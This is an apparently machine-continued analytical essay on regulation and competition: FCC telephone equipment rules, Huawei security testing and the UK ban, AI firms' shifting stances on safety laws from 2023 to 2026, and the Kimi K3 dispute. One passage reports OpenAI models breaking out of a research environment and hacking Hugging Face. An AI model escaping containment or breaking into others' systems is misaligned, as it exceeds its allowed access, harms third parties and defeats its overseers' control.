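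After the breakup, the FCC still reviewed AT&T's long-distance prices more closely than those of MCI and other competitors. AT&T asked for equal treatment, and the FCC granted it in 1995. The regional companies also asked for looser rules, but in 1987 Greene kept the 1982 agreement's bans on their selling long-distance service and making telephone equipment. AT&T now depended on the regional companies for local connections, as MCI had once depended on AT&T, and it opposed letting them into long distance. In 1996 Congress replaced the agreement with a law that let the regional companies sell long-distance service once they had opened their local networks to competitors.

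Each company's position on competition had followed its place in the market. The dangers that the Academy's panel had described did not change with AT&T's interests, and a voltage that could kill a technician in 1950 could still do so in 1996.

### Evidence on network harm after 1977

Under registration, people connected a wide range of equipment from many suppliers, including computer modems and answering machines. Lawrence reports that the number of firms making telephone equipment had already nearly doubled between 1967 and 1972, when AT&T still required its protective device. So the device did not keep competitors out, though it may have slowed them and raised their prices. The local companies bought 92 percent of their equipment from Western Electric in 1982, but only 58 percent in 1986.

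This competition did not bring the breakdown that AT&T had warned of, but the danger may have been small or the registration limits may have been working. In July 1999 the FCC held public meetings on whether it still needed the limits. It initially thought the industry might welcome their removal, and it wanted to know whether the telephone companies had exaggerated the danger.

Telephone companies, manufacturers and trade associations largely agreed that badly designed devices could still injure workers, damage equipment, disrupt billing and interfere with other people's calls. Some of them also benefited from the rules. Established manufacturers already knew how to meet the limits, and the Customs Service kept out unregistered equipment, including some from cheap competitors. But a Texas consumer advocate's office, which had no equipment to sell, also supported government rules. It pointed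 out that when a manufacturer's product harms the network, everyone on the network shares the cost.

The commission based its conclusion on this testimony and did not cite a count of accidents. The testimony is good evidence that the hazards remained possible without limits, but much weaker evidence of how often registered equipment had caused trouble or how much worse things would have been without the program.

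Registration had also slowed some new products. The FCC had to change its rules as technology changed, and in the meantime it allowed some equipment onto the network by waiver, including equipment for high-speed internet over telephone lines. In late 2000 it gave the job of setting technical limits to an industry council with balanced membership, according to the FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Adopting Technical Criteria and Approving Terminal Equipment* (2001). It replaced about 130 pages of technical rules with a few pages of principles. Manufacturers could have a private body certify a product or declare its compliance themselves. The FCC kept the power to settle disputes and enforce the limits. The Code of Federal Regulations still lists the same four kinds of harm.

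## Security objections to Huawei's network equipment

Engineers could certify a telephone because they knew what harm it might do and could measure it. Governments that objected to Huawei, a Chinese maker of network equipment, worried mainly about what the company might do years later, once its equipment was carrying their citizens' calls. Huawei's competitors also warned customers about it, and they had a commercial reason to do so. Huawei sold $32 billion of telecommunications equipment in 2011, and the consultant Roger Entner estimated in GBH's *Do Chinese Tech Firms Pose U.S. Security Threat* (2012) that it had undercut its rivals' bids by 20 to 50 percent.

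### What a hostile supplier could do

A telephone company that buys base stations and routers depends on their maker for software updates and repairs for years. If the maker wanted to do harm, or its government ordered it to, it might copy the calls and data passing through the equipment, or remotely shut the equipment down or change its settings. Even if it did none of these things, it would have influence over a country that could not run its networks without the maker's support.

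Inspecting the equipment only partly answers this worry. A build process turns source code, which programmers write, into binaries, the files that the equipment runs. An inspector who reads the source code must also show that it produced those binaries. Even a perfect inspection would cover only one version, and the maker could put something harmful into the next, so every update needs a new inspection.

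### The congressional warning and Cisco's slides

American officials had already blocked Huawei from buying 3Com, a networking company, when the House Intelligence Committee began to investigate Huawei. The committee did so partly at Huawei's request, according to MIT Technology Review's *Before Snowden, There Was Huawei* (2014). In October 2012 it called the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE a security threat and warned American companies not to do business with them. The public could not check the evidence because it was in a classified report. FEE's *Huawei's U.S. Competitors Among Those Pushing for Scrutiny of Chinese Tech Firm* (2012) quotes the Washington Post's judgment that this was "an ideal environment for U.S. businesses to gain an upper hand".

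The Post had also obtained a seven-page sales presentation by Cisco, the American networking company, which included the line "Fear of Huawei spreads globally". SiliconANGLE's *Cisco vs. Huawei* (2012) dates it to September 2011 and reports that Cisco used it to steer customers away from Huawei. Rob Lloyd, a Cisco executive, made a similar case openly, saying on a conference call that protecting customers' information was "not the forte of Huawei", according to eWeek's *Cisco, Huawei Networking Competition Heating Up*.

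It is less clear whether Cisco took this argument to Congress. Staff in three congressional offices told the Post that American technology firms had urged them to look harder at Huawei, in language like Cisco's. In a letter to the newspaper, Cisco's general counsel denied that Cisco had lobbied the committee on national security (Chandler, 2012). He said it had only answered a request for public information about its 2003–2004 intellectual property lawsuit with Huawei. Neither account is strong evidence, because the staff members were anonymous and Cisco had a reputation to protect.

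One of the staff members described competitors stirring up lawmakers who were "already wound up about China", according to TechRadar's *Cisco, US tech firms reportedly urged Congress to investigate Huawei, ZTE*. Some companies stood to gain whether or not they had lobbied. *Huawei, competitors discuss network security* (DeGrasse, 2012) noted that the warning could leave the North American market for 4G equipment wide open to suppliers such as Ericsson of Sweden.

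### What British testers found

Britain had allowed Huawei into its networks on condition that British experts could examine its products. They did this at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which opened in Oxfordshire in November 2010. Huawei owned HCSEC, but the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, came to direct its work. HCSEC's staff needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers. The head of the NCSC chaired an oversight board that published its findings every year. A Huawei executive was deputy chair, and British network operators had seats. Each year, Ernst & Young audited HCSEC's independence from Huawei's headquarters.

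In 2018 the centre evaluated 39 products and told operators about several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems. Many were basic mistakes, such as default passwords and weak cryptography. The centre also compared two major versions of the software for a 4G base station. The newer one was supposed to include all of Huawei's improvements but still had many major defects. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* describes "serious and systematic defects" in the company's software engineering and security. An attacker who knew of the flaws and could reach the equipment might disrupt a network or read its traffic. The NCSC did not believe that the defects resulted from Chinese state interference.

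The testers also struggled to show that they were inspecting the right software. They tried to rebuild four products from source code and compare the results with the binaries Huawei shipped, but Huawei's build process was too disorderly for them to be confident of a match. By the end of 2019 they had matched eight builds, each through a special effort that the NCSC doubted Huawei could sustain. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020), Britain's four mobile operators were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station in 2019. Huawei said that all five belonged to one global product line, but its patches changed so much of the software that the centre had to analyze separate code for each operator.

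Huawei had promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its software engineering. In 2019 the testers found critical flaws in its fixed-line products, including one product that had already gone through the improvement program. Huawei repaired the flaws, but the repairs introduced another major fault. As far as the NCSC knew, nobody had exploited the flaws in Britain. The next report found progress on specific faults but "no overall improvement" in quality during 2020, according to Total Telecom's *The good, the bad and the unclear*.

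These findings deserve more trust than Cisco's slides or Huawei's denials, because a board that included a Huawei executive unanimously approved the 2019 and 2020 reports. The findings embarrassed Huawei but did not support claims that testers had caught it spying. The centre examined only Huawei's products, so its reports could not be used to judge whether Nokia's or Ericsson's software was better. Poor engineering also makes sabotage harder to rule out, since a deliberate flaw could look like a mistake.

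### Why Britain moved from limits to removal

In January 2020 British officials still thought they could manage the risk. Guidance from the NCSC (2020) classed Huawei as a "high risk vendor", partly because a 2017 Chinese intelligence law could allow the state to order it to harm Britain. Operators were to keep such suppliers out of the core, the systems that control a network, and away from sites important to national security. Elsewhere in 5G and full-fiber networks, these suppliers could provide at most 35 percent of each type of equipment. The cap limited the damage Huawei could do while keeping another supplier in the market. BT, a large British operator, expected to spend £500 million over five years to comply, according to Computer Weekly's *Huawei hits out at fresh UK network probe*.

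American sanctions then undermined this plan. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts a company's access to American technology. Huawei had stockpiled parts and replaced many American components with chips designed by its subsidiary HiSilicon, and the NCSC thought that its testers could handle the changes. In May 2020 the Commerce Department extended the controls to chips that Huawei designed and other companies made with American tools anywhere in the world. Huawei could try to fit generic chips into products designed around its own, or find a way to make chips without American technology, which would normally take decades.

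The NCSC concluded that gaining confidence in the redesigned equipment might be impossible. It doubted that Huawei's engineers could change the chips safely, and its testers would know nothing about any new chip-making tools. There was also a risk that the sanctions would stop Huawei from sending equipment and designs to the testing centre, which was on the Entity List because it was part of Huawei's British company. By the time of the HCSEC Oversight Board's 2021 report, the centre belonged to a separate company.

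In July 2020 the government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of that year and told operators to remove what they had from their 5G networks by 2027. It estimated that these measures and the January limits would together delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion, according to Hansard's *UK Telecommunications* (2020). The NCSC had advised against quickly removing Huawei's equipment from every network, because replacing so much at once would be more dangerous than leaving it in place. It was prepared to let Huawei keep supplying fiber equipment for a transitional period, because Nokia was the only other major supplier and depending on one company would have made the network more fragile.

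Britain changed its policy in response to American sanctions on Huawei, not because testers had found a hidden way into the equipment. CFR's *United Kingdom Bans Huawei 5G Networks* reports that the sanctions "changed the risk calculus". Some European governments had cited Britain's earlier confidence as a reason for allowing Huawei. The reversal supported Washington's original warnings much less than it may have seemed to, because American policy had created part of the risk that British officials were now trying to avoid.

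### American restrictions and the cost of replacement

American regulators relied less on testing. In 2019 the FCC barred carriers from spending federal telephone and internet subsidies on equipment from companies that it considered security threats. A law signed in March 2020 created the "Rip and Replace" program to help carriers pay to remove such equipment. Congress initially provided about $1.9 billion, enough for 39.5 percent of the approved costs, which implies a total of almost $5 billion. In December 2024 it let the FCC borrow up to $3.08 billion more. The agency repaid the loan in 2026 after a spectrum auction raised $3.572 billion, as Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* reports.

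By June 2026 carriers had finished 53 of the program's 126 projects, up from 13 six months earlier, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). The FCC gave most of the unfinished projects more time, which the law allows only if the carrier is not to blame for the delay. The agency has also been widening its restrictions. Law360's *FCC Wants To Extend Covered List's Reach To Components* describes its plan to bar the parts inside listed equipment as well as the finished products. In September 2026 Representatives Brett Guthrie and Frank Pallone introduced a bill to increase oversight of the Covered List, according to Neenan's *Guthrie, Pallone Introduce Bill to Increase Oversight of FCC Covered List* (2026).

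The European Union is considering a law that would require operators to remove high-risk equipment. GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile operators' trade body, put the cost at up to $46 billion, about three times the European Commission's estimate (Huang, *EU push to remove Huawei, ZTE gear*, 2026). The chief executives of 17 European operators warned that the proposal could drain money they needed for 5G and 6G. Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, publicized their statement in *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026). In Canada, Bell and Telus, two of the largest operators, would not commit to the government's original removal deadline (Legree, *Bell, Telus unclear on timeline for removing Huawei equipment*, 2026). Operators would have to replace the equipment, so their objections and cost estimates need as much checking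 as an equipment maker's warnings.

### Judging a claim about future conduct

There is little evidence of what Huawei's rivals wanted from regulators before Huawei became a serious competitor. Cisco's 2003 lawsuit concerned intellectual property. By 2011 Cisco was citing national security to urge customers to avoid Huawei altogether. That comes close to seeking exclusion, but Cisco was asking its customers and denied asking Congress.

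The restrictions on Huawei did not cover its Western rivals' equipment, and those rivals did not have to open their software to a testing centre like Huawei's. The British criteria were somewhat more even-handed than a ban on one country's companies. They covered a supplier's engineering, its past conduct and its government's power over it, and the NCSC warned operators not to assume that every high-risk supplier was Chinese. American companies faced similar suspicion after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, and some began talking about lost sales abroad.

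British testers checked the quality of Huawei's software thoroughly, but no tester could check whether the company would obey a future order from Beijing. In principle, a meter can show whether a telephone puts a dangerous voltage on the line. No comparable test could prove or refute the claim about Huawei's future conduct, so a competitor can keep making such a claim without the risk that a test will disprove it.

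Cisco's commercial interest made its warnings weak evidence, but they could still be true. The NCSC, which sold no equipment, also considered Huawei a high risk. It relied on China's intelligence law, its assessment that the Chinese state had carried out cyberattacks on Britain, and the defects its own testers had found. None of that establishes what Huawei would do, but a government can reasonably limit its dependence on a supplier without knowing that. The 35 percent cap was such a limit, and Britain replaced it with a ban on new Huawei 5G equipment only after the sanctions made testing unreliable.

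Some objections to Chinese AI models resemble the case against Huawei, but an open-weight model does not depend on its maker as a base station does, because people can run downloaded weights without contacting the developer. Testers can also keep examining the exact version people use, although any harmful behavior trained into the weights would still be there. Worries about updates and remote control apply much more directly to a Chinese model that people use through the developer's own service.

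## How AI companies' positions on safety laws moved from 2023 to 2026

AI companies have made many of their requests in signed letters and public testimony, which makes it easier to see when each one changed its position and what else was happening at the time. Cisco's case was less clear, because the company and its critics never agreed on what it had told Congress about Huawei.

### From licenses to voluntary assessments

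In May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license the most capable AI models. The agency "could take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards", he said, according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. OpenAI, then the leading developer, would have needed a license itself, but it could have afforded the process more easily than a newcomer. Revoking a license would also have worked much better against closed models, since nobody can recall downloaded weights.

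By March 2024 OpenAI was asking for less regulation. When the Commerce Department requested comments on open-weight models, OpenAI (2024) did not mention licenses in its reply. It said that anyone spending hundreds of millions of dollars or more on a model, open or closed, should assess whether it could cause a catastrophe and, if the risk was high, add safeguards before release. Developers of cheaper models would not have to do this, because the assessment could take up a large part of their budget. OpenAI also praised the government's voluntary approach to testing.

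In the same comment, OpenAI gave a safety reason for keeping its best models closed. OpenAI and Microsoft had recently caught government-backed hackers using OpenAI's models and stopped them, which they could not have done if the hackers had been running the models on their own machines. OpenAI also had a commercial reason. When it put GPT-3 behind a paid service in 2020, it said the income would help pay for its research and that it could respond to misuse more easily. Either reason could explain the decision.

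OpenAI had also tested whether its own model, GPT-4, would help someone create a biological threat. It found no significant marginal risk, meaning the danger a release adds to what people can already do with other tools. The result gave little support for licensing the models of the day, though Altman had been thinking mainly of later ones.

### What California's SB 1047 required

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill that forced companies to take a position on legal duties. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training one, a developer had to write a safety plan, publish a redacted copy, secure the model against theft and be able to shut it down.

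Before releasing the model, the developer had to test whether it could cause or materially enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. It had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours, and from 2026 it would have to hire an outside auditor every year. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the maximum penalties would be $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for each later one.

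The bill did not exempt open-weight models. Its shutdown duty covered only the copies a developer controlled, so developers did not have to recall downloads. But in their safety tests, they had to consider what other people might do to a model after release, including fine-tuning it and removing its safeguards. The original developer had to take reasonable care to prevent modified copies from causing critical harm. Someone who modified the model took on a developer's duties only if they fine-tuned it with at least 3 × 10^25 operations and at a cost of more than $10 million.

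These duties would have been heavier for open developers whose models had dangerous abilities. A closed developer could rely on training the model to refuse harmful requests and on watching for misuse, while an open developer would have to show that the model was still acceptably safe after a stranger had removed the refusals. The extra burden came from a real difference in risk. The bill did not count harm from information that ordinary people could easily find elsewhere, which protected open developers whose models added little danger.

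### The companies' positions before and after the amendments

Lawmakers amended the bill in mid-August 2024 to drop a proposed state agency called the Frontier Model Division, remove the threat of perjury charges and narrow the state's power to sue before any harm had happened.

| Company | Before the amendments | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In discussions with Wiener's staff | Opposed the bill |
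| Anthropic | Would support it only if amended | Thought its benefits probably outweighed its costs |
| Google | Warned that it would make California a bad place to develop AI | Thanked the governor for vetoing it |
| Meta | Objected to the duties on open developers | Welcomed the veto |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Said that it favored closed models | Its co-founder thanked the governor |

Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models, was the only one of the five to move toward the bill. On July 23 Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's appropriations committee that it did not support the bill as written. It wanted the law to require each company to publish a safety plan but let the company decide what the plan contained. Under its proposal, the state could act before a catastrophe only if a company failed to publish or follow a plan, lied about it or created an imminent danger. After a catastrophe,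 a company would share the liability if its inadequate plan had contributed.

Anthropic already had a plan like this and had applied it to two product launches. It called the work a reasonable burden for any company that could afford to train a covered model. In this respect Anthropic was like the firm in the invented example that already pays for safety voluntarily and gains if its rivals have to pay too. But Anthropic also asked lawmakers to weaken the bill for everyone, which a company trying to burden its rivals would have less reason to do.

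Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom about SB 1047 on August 21, 2024. He complained that some companies still had no safety plan and that nothing stopped others from misleading the public about theirs. Anthropic (2024) estimated that lawmakers had moved the bill about halfway to the version it wanted. They had not given companies 15 days to report incidents, as Anthropic had asked, or dropped a rule requiring cloud companies to check the identity of large customers. Amodei was "not certain" that the bill's benefits outweighed its costs. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called this waffling.

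OpenAI came out against the bill on the same day. OpenAI (2024) supported its aim but argued that federal agencies had the expertise to handle national security, and that differing state laws would slow American companies competing with China. It also wanted federal officials to decide the balance between open and closed models. This was consistent with Altman's 2023 request for a federal agency. But Congress was not close to creating one, so without the California bill there would be no binding rule. Amodei concluded in his letter that Congress probably would not act in time.

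OpenAI and Anthropic both sold closed models and had seen similar evidence of danger, but they reached opposite conclusions about the same text. Their commercial interests as closed developers alone therefore do not explain either position very well.

Meta had more to lose from the rules on modified copies because people had downloaded its Llama models more than 300 million times, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Meta argued that developers would stop releasing models openly if they were held responsible for everything others did with them. In a June letter, quoted in Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, it also objected to "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". Anthropic similarly said that AI safety was a young field and that researchers were still working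 out the best practices. Google's letter was mainly about California's business climate, according to The Markup. Both companies' statements after the veto are in The Verge.

In a letter to Wiener on August 2, before the amendments, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz disclosed that it had invested in nearly 100 AI companies, including developers of open models (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). The firm argued that large companies had "armies of lawyers" to handle compliance and startups did not, which is the usual account of how rules raise rivals' costs. It also claimed that the shutdown duty covered models outside a developer's control, but the final text excludes those models.

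The firm's warning that the bill would soon cover startups was weaker. Its letter counted three existing models above a threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, but that threshold applied to fine-tuning someone else's model. These three companies had trained their own models, for which the threshold was more than three times higher. The warning was more plausible for future models, since the computing used to train models was growing about fourfold a year. But a model also had to cost more than $100 million to train, and few startups could spend that much.

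Organizations with less money at stake had similar worries about openness. Mozilla (2024) raised them in a joint letter with Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and the nonprofit research group EleutherAI. The AI Alliance, a pro-openness coalition that IBM and Meta had launched, said its concerns remained after the amendments. In its *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), NetChoice opposed any regulation of model development and wanted the law to punish misuse instead.

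The bill's supporters included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI competed with OpenAI (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). Representative Zoe Lofgren, one of eight California Democrats in Congress who opposed it, saw "very little public safety benefit", according to Roll Call (2024). Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI and trade groups representing Google and Meta also lobbied against it, Michigan Public (2024) reported. Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

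Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, open models from overseas, probably China, would overtake American ones within a year. The bill failed, but by 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, so the bill could not have been the main cause of their lead.

### OpenAI's requests after DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower price. In a submission to the White House that March, OpenAI called DeepSeek state-controlled and suggested that the United States and its closest allies ban Chinese models that endangered privacy or security. This request to exclude Chinese models resembled the case against Huawei.

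Altman testified to the Senate again in May 2025, at a hearing on American competitiveness. He told senators to keep doing what had worked and "not make a silly mistake". Fortune (2025) called the testimony "worlds away" from his 2023 appearance.

Wiener had written a lighter bill, SB 53. His office said in a California State Senate press release that it would put the companies' voluntary safety commitments into law to create "a level playing field". On August 11 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote to Newsom proposing that California treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI had already committed to both. Lehane did not endorse SB 53 in the letter, and he warned that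 Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would benefit from rules that burdened their American competitors.

In the letter, OpenAI asked California to relax the rule because of a rival that the rule might not cover. It also made a reasonable safety argument, that federal testers had access to secret information and expertise that California lacked. But under its proposal, California would have accepted a signature as proof of compliance without checking whether the other program covered the same risks.

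OpenAI also released open-weight models that August, so it now had products on both sides of the dispute. Meta had argued in 2024 that SB 1047 would discourage open release, but in July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about which models it released openly. He gave safety as the reason, though a company planning to sell access to its best models would also have a commercial reason to release fewer of them.

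### Support for state laws in 2025 and 2026

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047 (Daily Journal, *Tech groups press Newsom to veto more AI and social media bills*, 2025). Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 earlier that month, before the legislature's final vote. The law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report serious incidents within 15 days, the period Anthropic had asked for in 2024. It also protects whistleblowers.

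New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours, according to The Paypers' article *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, adds annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster called it the first state law to require them.

Massachusetts was considering its own safety law in July 2026. Anthropic endorsed a version that required independent tests for catastrophic risk every six months and public reports on the results. It also let the attorney general sue companies that broke the rules and seek civil penalties. Several weeks later, OpenAI endorsed a weaker version without these provisions, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Two years earlier, Anthropic had asked California to limit what the state could do before a catastrophe.

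OpenAI soon moved closer to Anthropic's position. On September 9 Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory federal safety rules based on what models can do. He wrote that OpenAI had supported California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and that it supported independent audits in the Massachusetts legislation. He wanted states to keep passing such laws until Congress acted, because he thought Congress could later adopt the rules they had in common. In 2024 OpenAI's main argument against SB 1047 had been the danger of a patchwork of state laws.

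Lehane gave no dates for OpenAI's support of the three state laws. That day he also endorsed four more California bills that had already passed the legislature. Endorsing a bill at that stage takes less commitment than backing it while lawmakers are still deciding what it should require. It still had some value because Newsom could veto the bills, as he had vetoed SB 1047 after both chambers passed it easily. One of the four, SB 813, sets up a process for approving independent organizations to assess AI risks. The AI Now Institute had criticized a 2025 version for letting companies certify their own models and then use the certificate as a defense against lawsuits.

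Lehane wrote that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills in the past but had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. He wanted the federal rules to cover only the few laboratories with the most capable models. He said the rules should not become "open-weights policy by another name" and noted that OpenAI had signed a July open letter supporting open models. But Axios reported that summer that both OpenAI and Anthropic were warning officials in Washington about the risks of powerful open-weight models.

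### Campaign money

The companies and their executives also spent money on elections. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed a new political committee, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million to oppose AI regulation they considered excessive. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

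Brockman, OpenAI's president, was therefore helping to fund a campaign against the sponsor of a law that OpenAI later listed among those it had supported. He made the donations personally, but lawmakers could reasonably consider them when judging how firmly OpenAI supported the law. Anthropic's donation was consistent with its public position, although it also had a financial stake in the result.

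### New evidence or new competition

New evidence does not easily explain OpenAI's move away from licensing in 2023 and 2024, because nothing in that period showed that future models would be less dangerous. Growing competition is one possible explanation. Another is that Altman's proposal had turned into an actual bill with audits and penalties, and OpenAI may have sincerely supported regulation in general but disliked the first specific law it would have to obey.

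The timing is more informative for 2025. Wiener's office pointed out that the companies' own reports showed "concerning capability jumps" in several kinds of threat. OpenAI asked for lighter rules that year and cited Chinese competition. Evidence of danger should have led it to ask for stricter rules, so competition better explains its requests. Its warnings about DeepSeek could still have been correct.

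In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a research environment and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and said that its unreleased Astra model posed "critical" cybersecurity risks, Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* That same summer, powerful Chinese open-weight models were competing with OpenAI's products. Either the security risks or the competition could explain why OpenAI changed its mind about safety laws, and the dates alone can't show which did.

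The details of OpenAI's requests help a little in judging whether new evidence or competition changed its position. Lehane wanted companies to notify victims promptly when their models break into someone else's systems during development or testing. That rule would have applied to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack and would do little to hold back a cheaper rival, so it fits the new-evidence explanation better. OpenAI's warnings about open-weight models fit either explanation, because those models were both harder to control and cheaper to use.

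Anthropic's record is more consistent. In August 2024, before DeepSeek's breakthrough, Amodei wrote that detailed rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, once the industry had better established practices. Within two years, Anthropic was backing regular outside testing and civil penalties. But its annual revenue had grown to about $65 billion by August 2026, so it could afford strict rules much more easily.

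David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, accuses Anthropic of using fear to win rules that only it can easily meet. Amodei replied in August 2026 that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow down the leading companies and give smaller ones an advantage. He said that many of the rules it has favored exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets, and that he wanted to leave room for open-weight models. The exemptions are good evidence that Anthropic is not trying to shut out small startups. They are weaker evidence that it is not trying to hold back the competitors that threaten it most, which are large or well-funded companies with models nearly as capable as its own.

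Anthropic and Amodei used words about risk, regulation or restrictions about eight times as often as OpenAI and Altman in 2026, according to a Financial Times analysis summarized in Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026). In June, the US government temporarily barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, and some critics blamed the company's own warnings. If the warnings cost Anthropic sales, it is more believable that they were sincere and not only a sales tactic, but the lost sales aren't evidence that the models are dangerous.

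OpenAI and Anthropic would both have to follow the rules they now support. Meta would also have had to follow SB 1047, which it opposed. Andreessen Horowitz did not develop models, but the companies it invested in would have paid some of the cost or gained from an exemption.

None of these companies' letters on SB 1047 relied on a test by someone who had nothing to lose by reporting the opposite result. Anthropic cited its own work with biological and cyber experts, and Andreessen Horowitz cited the burden on companies like those it had funded. SB 53 is narrower than SB 1047. It mainly requires developers to publish their safety practices and report incidents, and it does not include SB 1047's annual audits. But lawmakers need outside tests as well as disclosure to check a developer's claims. Illinois's audits will not start until 2028, and before then states will depend heavily on what developers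 report about themselves.

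## The dispute over Kimi K3 and Chinese open-weight models in 2026

On July 16, 2026, the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 through its own paid service and promised to publish the weights on July 27. K3 performed nearly as well as the best models OpenAI and Anthropic were selling. Over the next eleven days, American officials threatened Chinese developers with sanctions, a group of technology companies published a letter defending open-weight models, and OpenAI and Google signed it. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why on July 27.

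### K3's ability, price and users

Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks AI models, scored K3 at 57 on an index that combines nine evaluations. K3 ranked third, about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The firm also calculated what each model cost per task.

| Model | Type | Index score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | About the same as K3 | $1.80 |
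| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | Higher than K3 | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight from July 27 | 57 | $0.94 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight, Chinese | 51 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open-weight, Chinese | 44 | $0.04 |

K3 was not as cheap as the reaction to it suggested. It cost about half as much per task as Opus 4.8 but only 10 percent less than Sol. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) put K3's price close to that of Anthropic's mid-tier models. Other companies can host K3 once they have the weights and may charge less than Moonshot, though running a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes a lot of expensive hardware.

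The very cheap Chinese models were the older ones. A million tasks like those in the index would cost a company about $1.8 million with Opus 4.8, $320,000 with GLM-5.2 and $40,000 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Many companies evidently found the weaker models good enough. OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers send work to competing models, counts the tokens, or short pieces of text, that each model processes. By August Chinese models carried more than 60 percent of its traffic, according to Fortune (2026), while the American share had fallen from about 70 percent to 30 percent in a year. By mid-July, when K3 had barely come out, American companies were sending 58 percent of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models, up from under 10 percent a year earlier, by an estimate in eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026).

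These shares probably overstate how much income the American labs were losing. OpenRouter does not count customers who buy directly from a lab, and its users are probably more willing than most to switch. A token also counts the same whether the customer paid a lot for it or almost nothing.

### The restrictions officials considered

Officials had been looking for ways to restrict Chinese models since 2025. That year the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese developers to the Entity List, the export blacklist it had used against Huawei, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). It also drafted supply-chain rules against Chinese open-weight models, but advisers who favored lighter regulation blocked them, The Decoder reports. Under another plan, American companies could have hosted Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models'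 security and accepted liability for any breach (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)).

K3 gave the supporters of these ideas a new argument. On July 22 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distillation, meaning that it trained K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Critics dispute the accusation. Within hours Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table" for distillation that amounted to theft.

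It is unclear whether any of these tools could keep a published model out of the country. Axios' sources thought an Entity List designation would effectively cut off American access. Stout (2026) argues in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that it would not, because the list restricts what Americans may export to a company, and downloading a free file exports nothing. The main emergency-powers law also exempts informational materials, and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. A developer whose weights are already on thousands of computers has nothing left to supply, unlike Huawei, which had to keep supplying its customers. A listing could still frighten American cloud companies out of hosting the model, which would have the effect of a partial ban.

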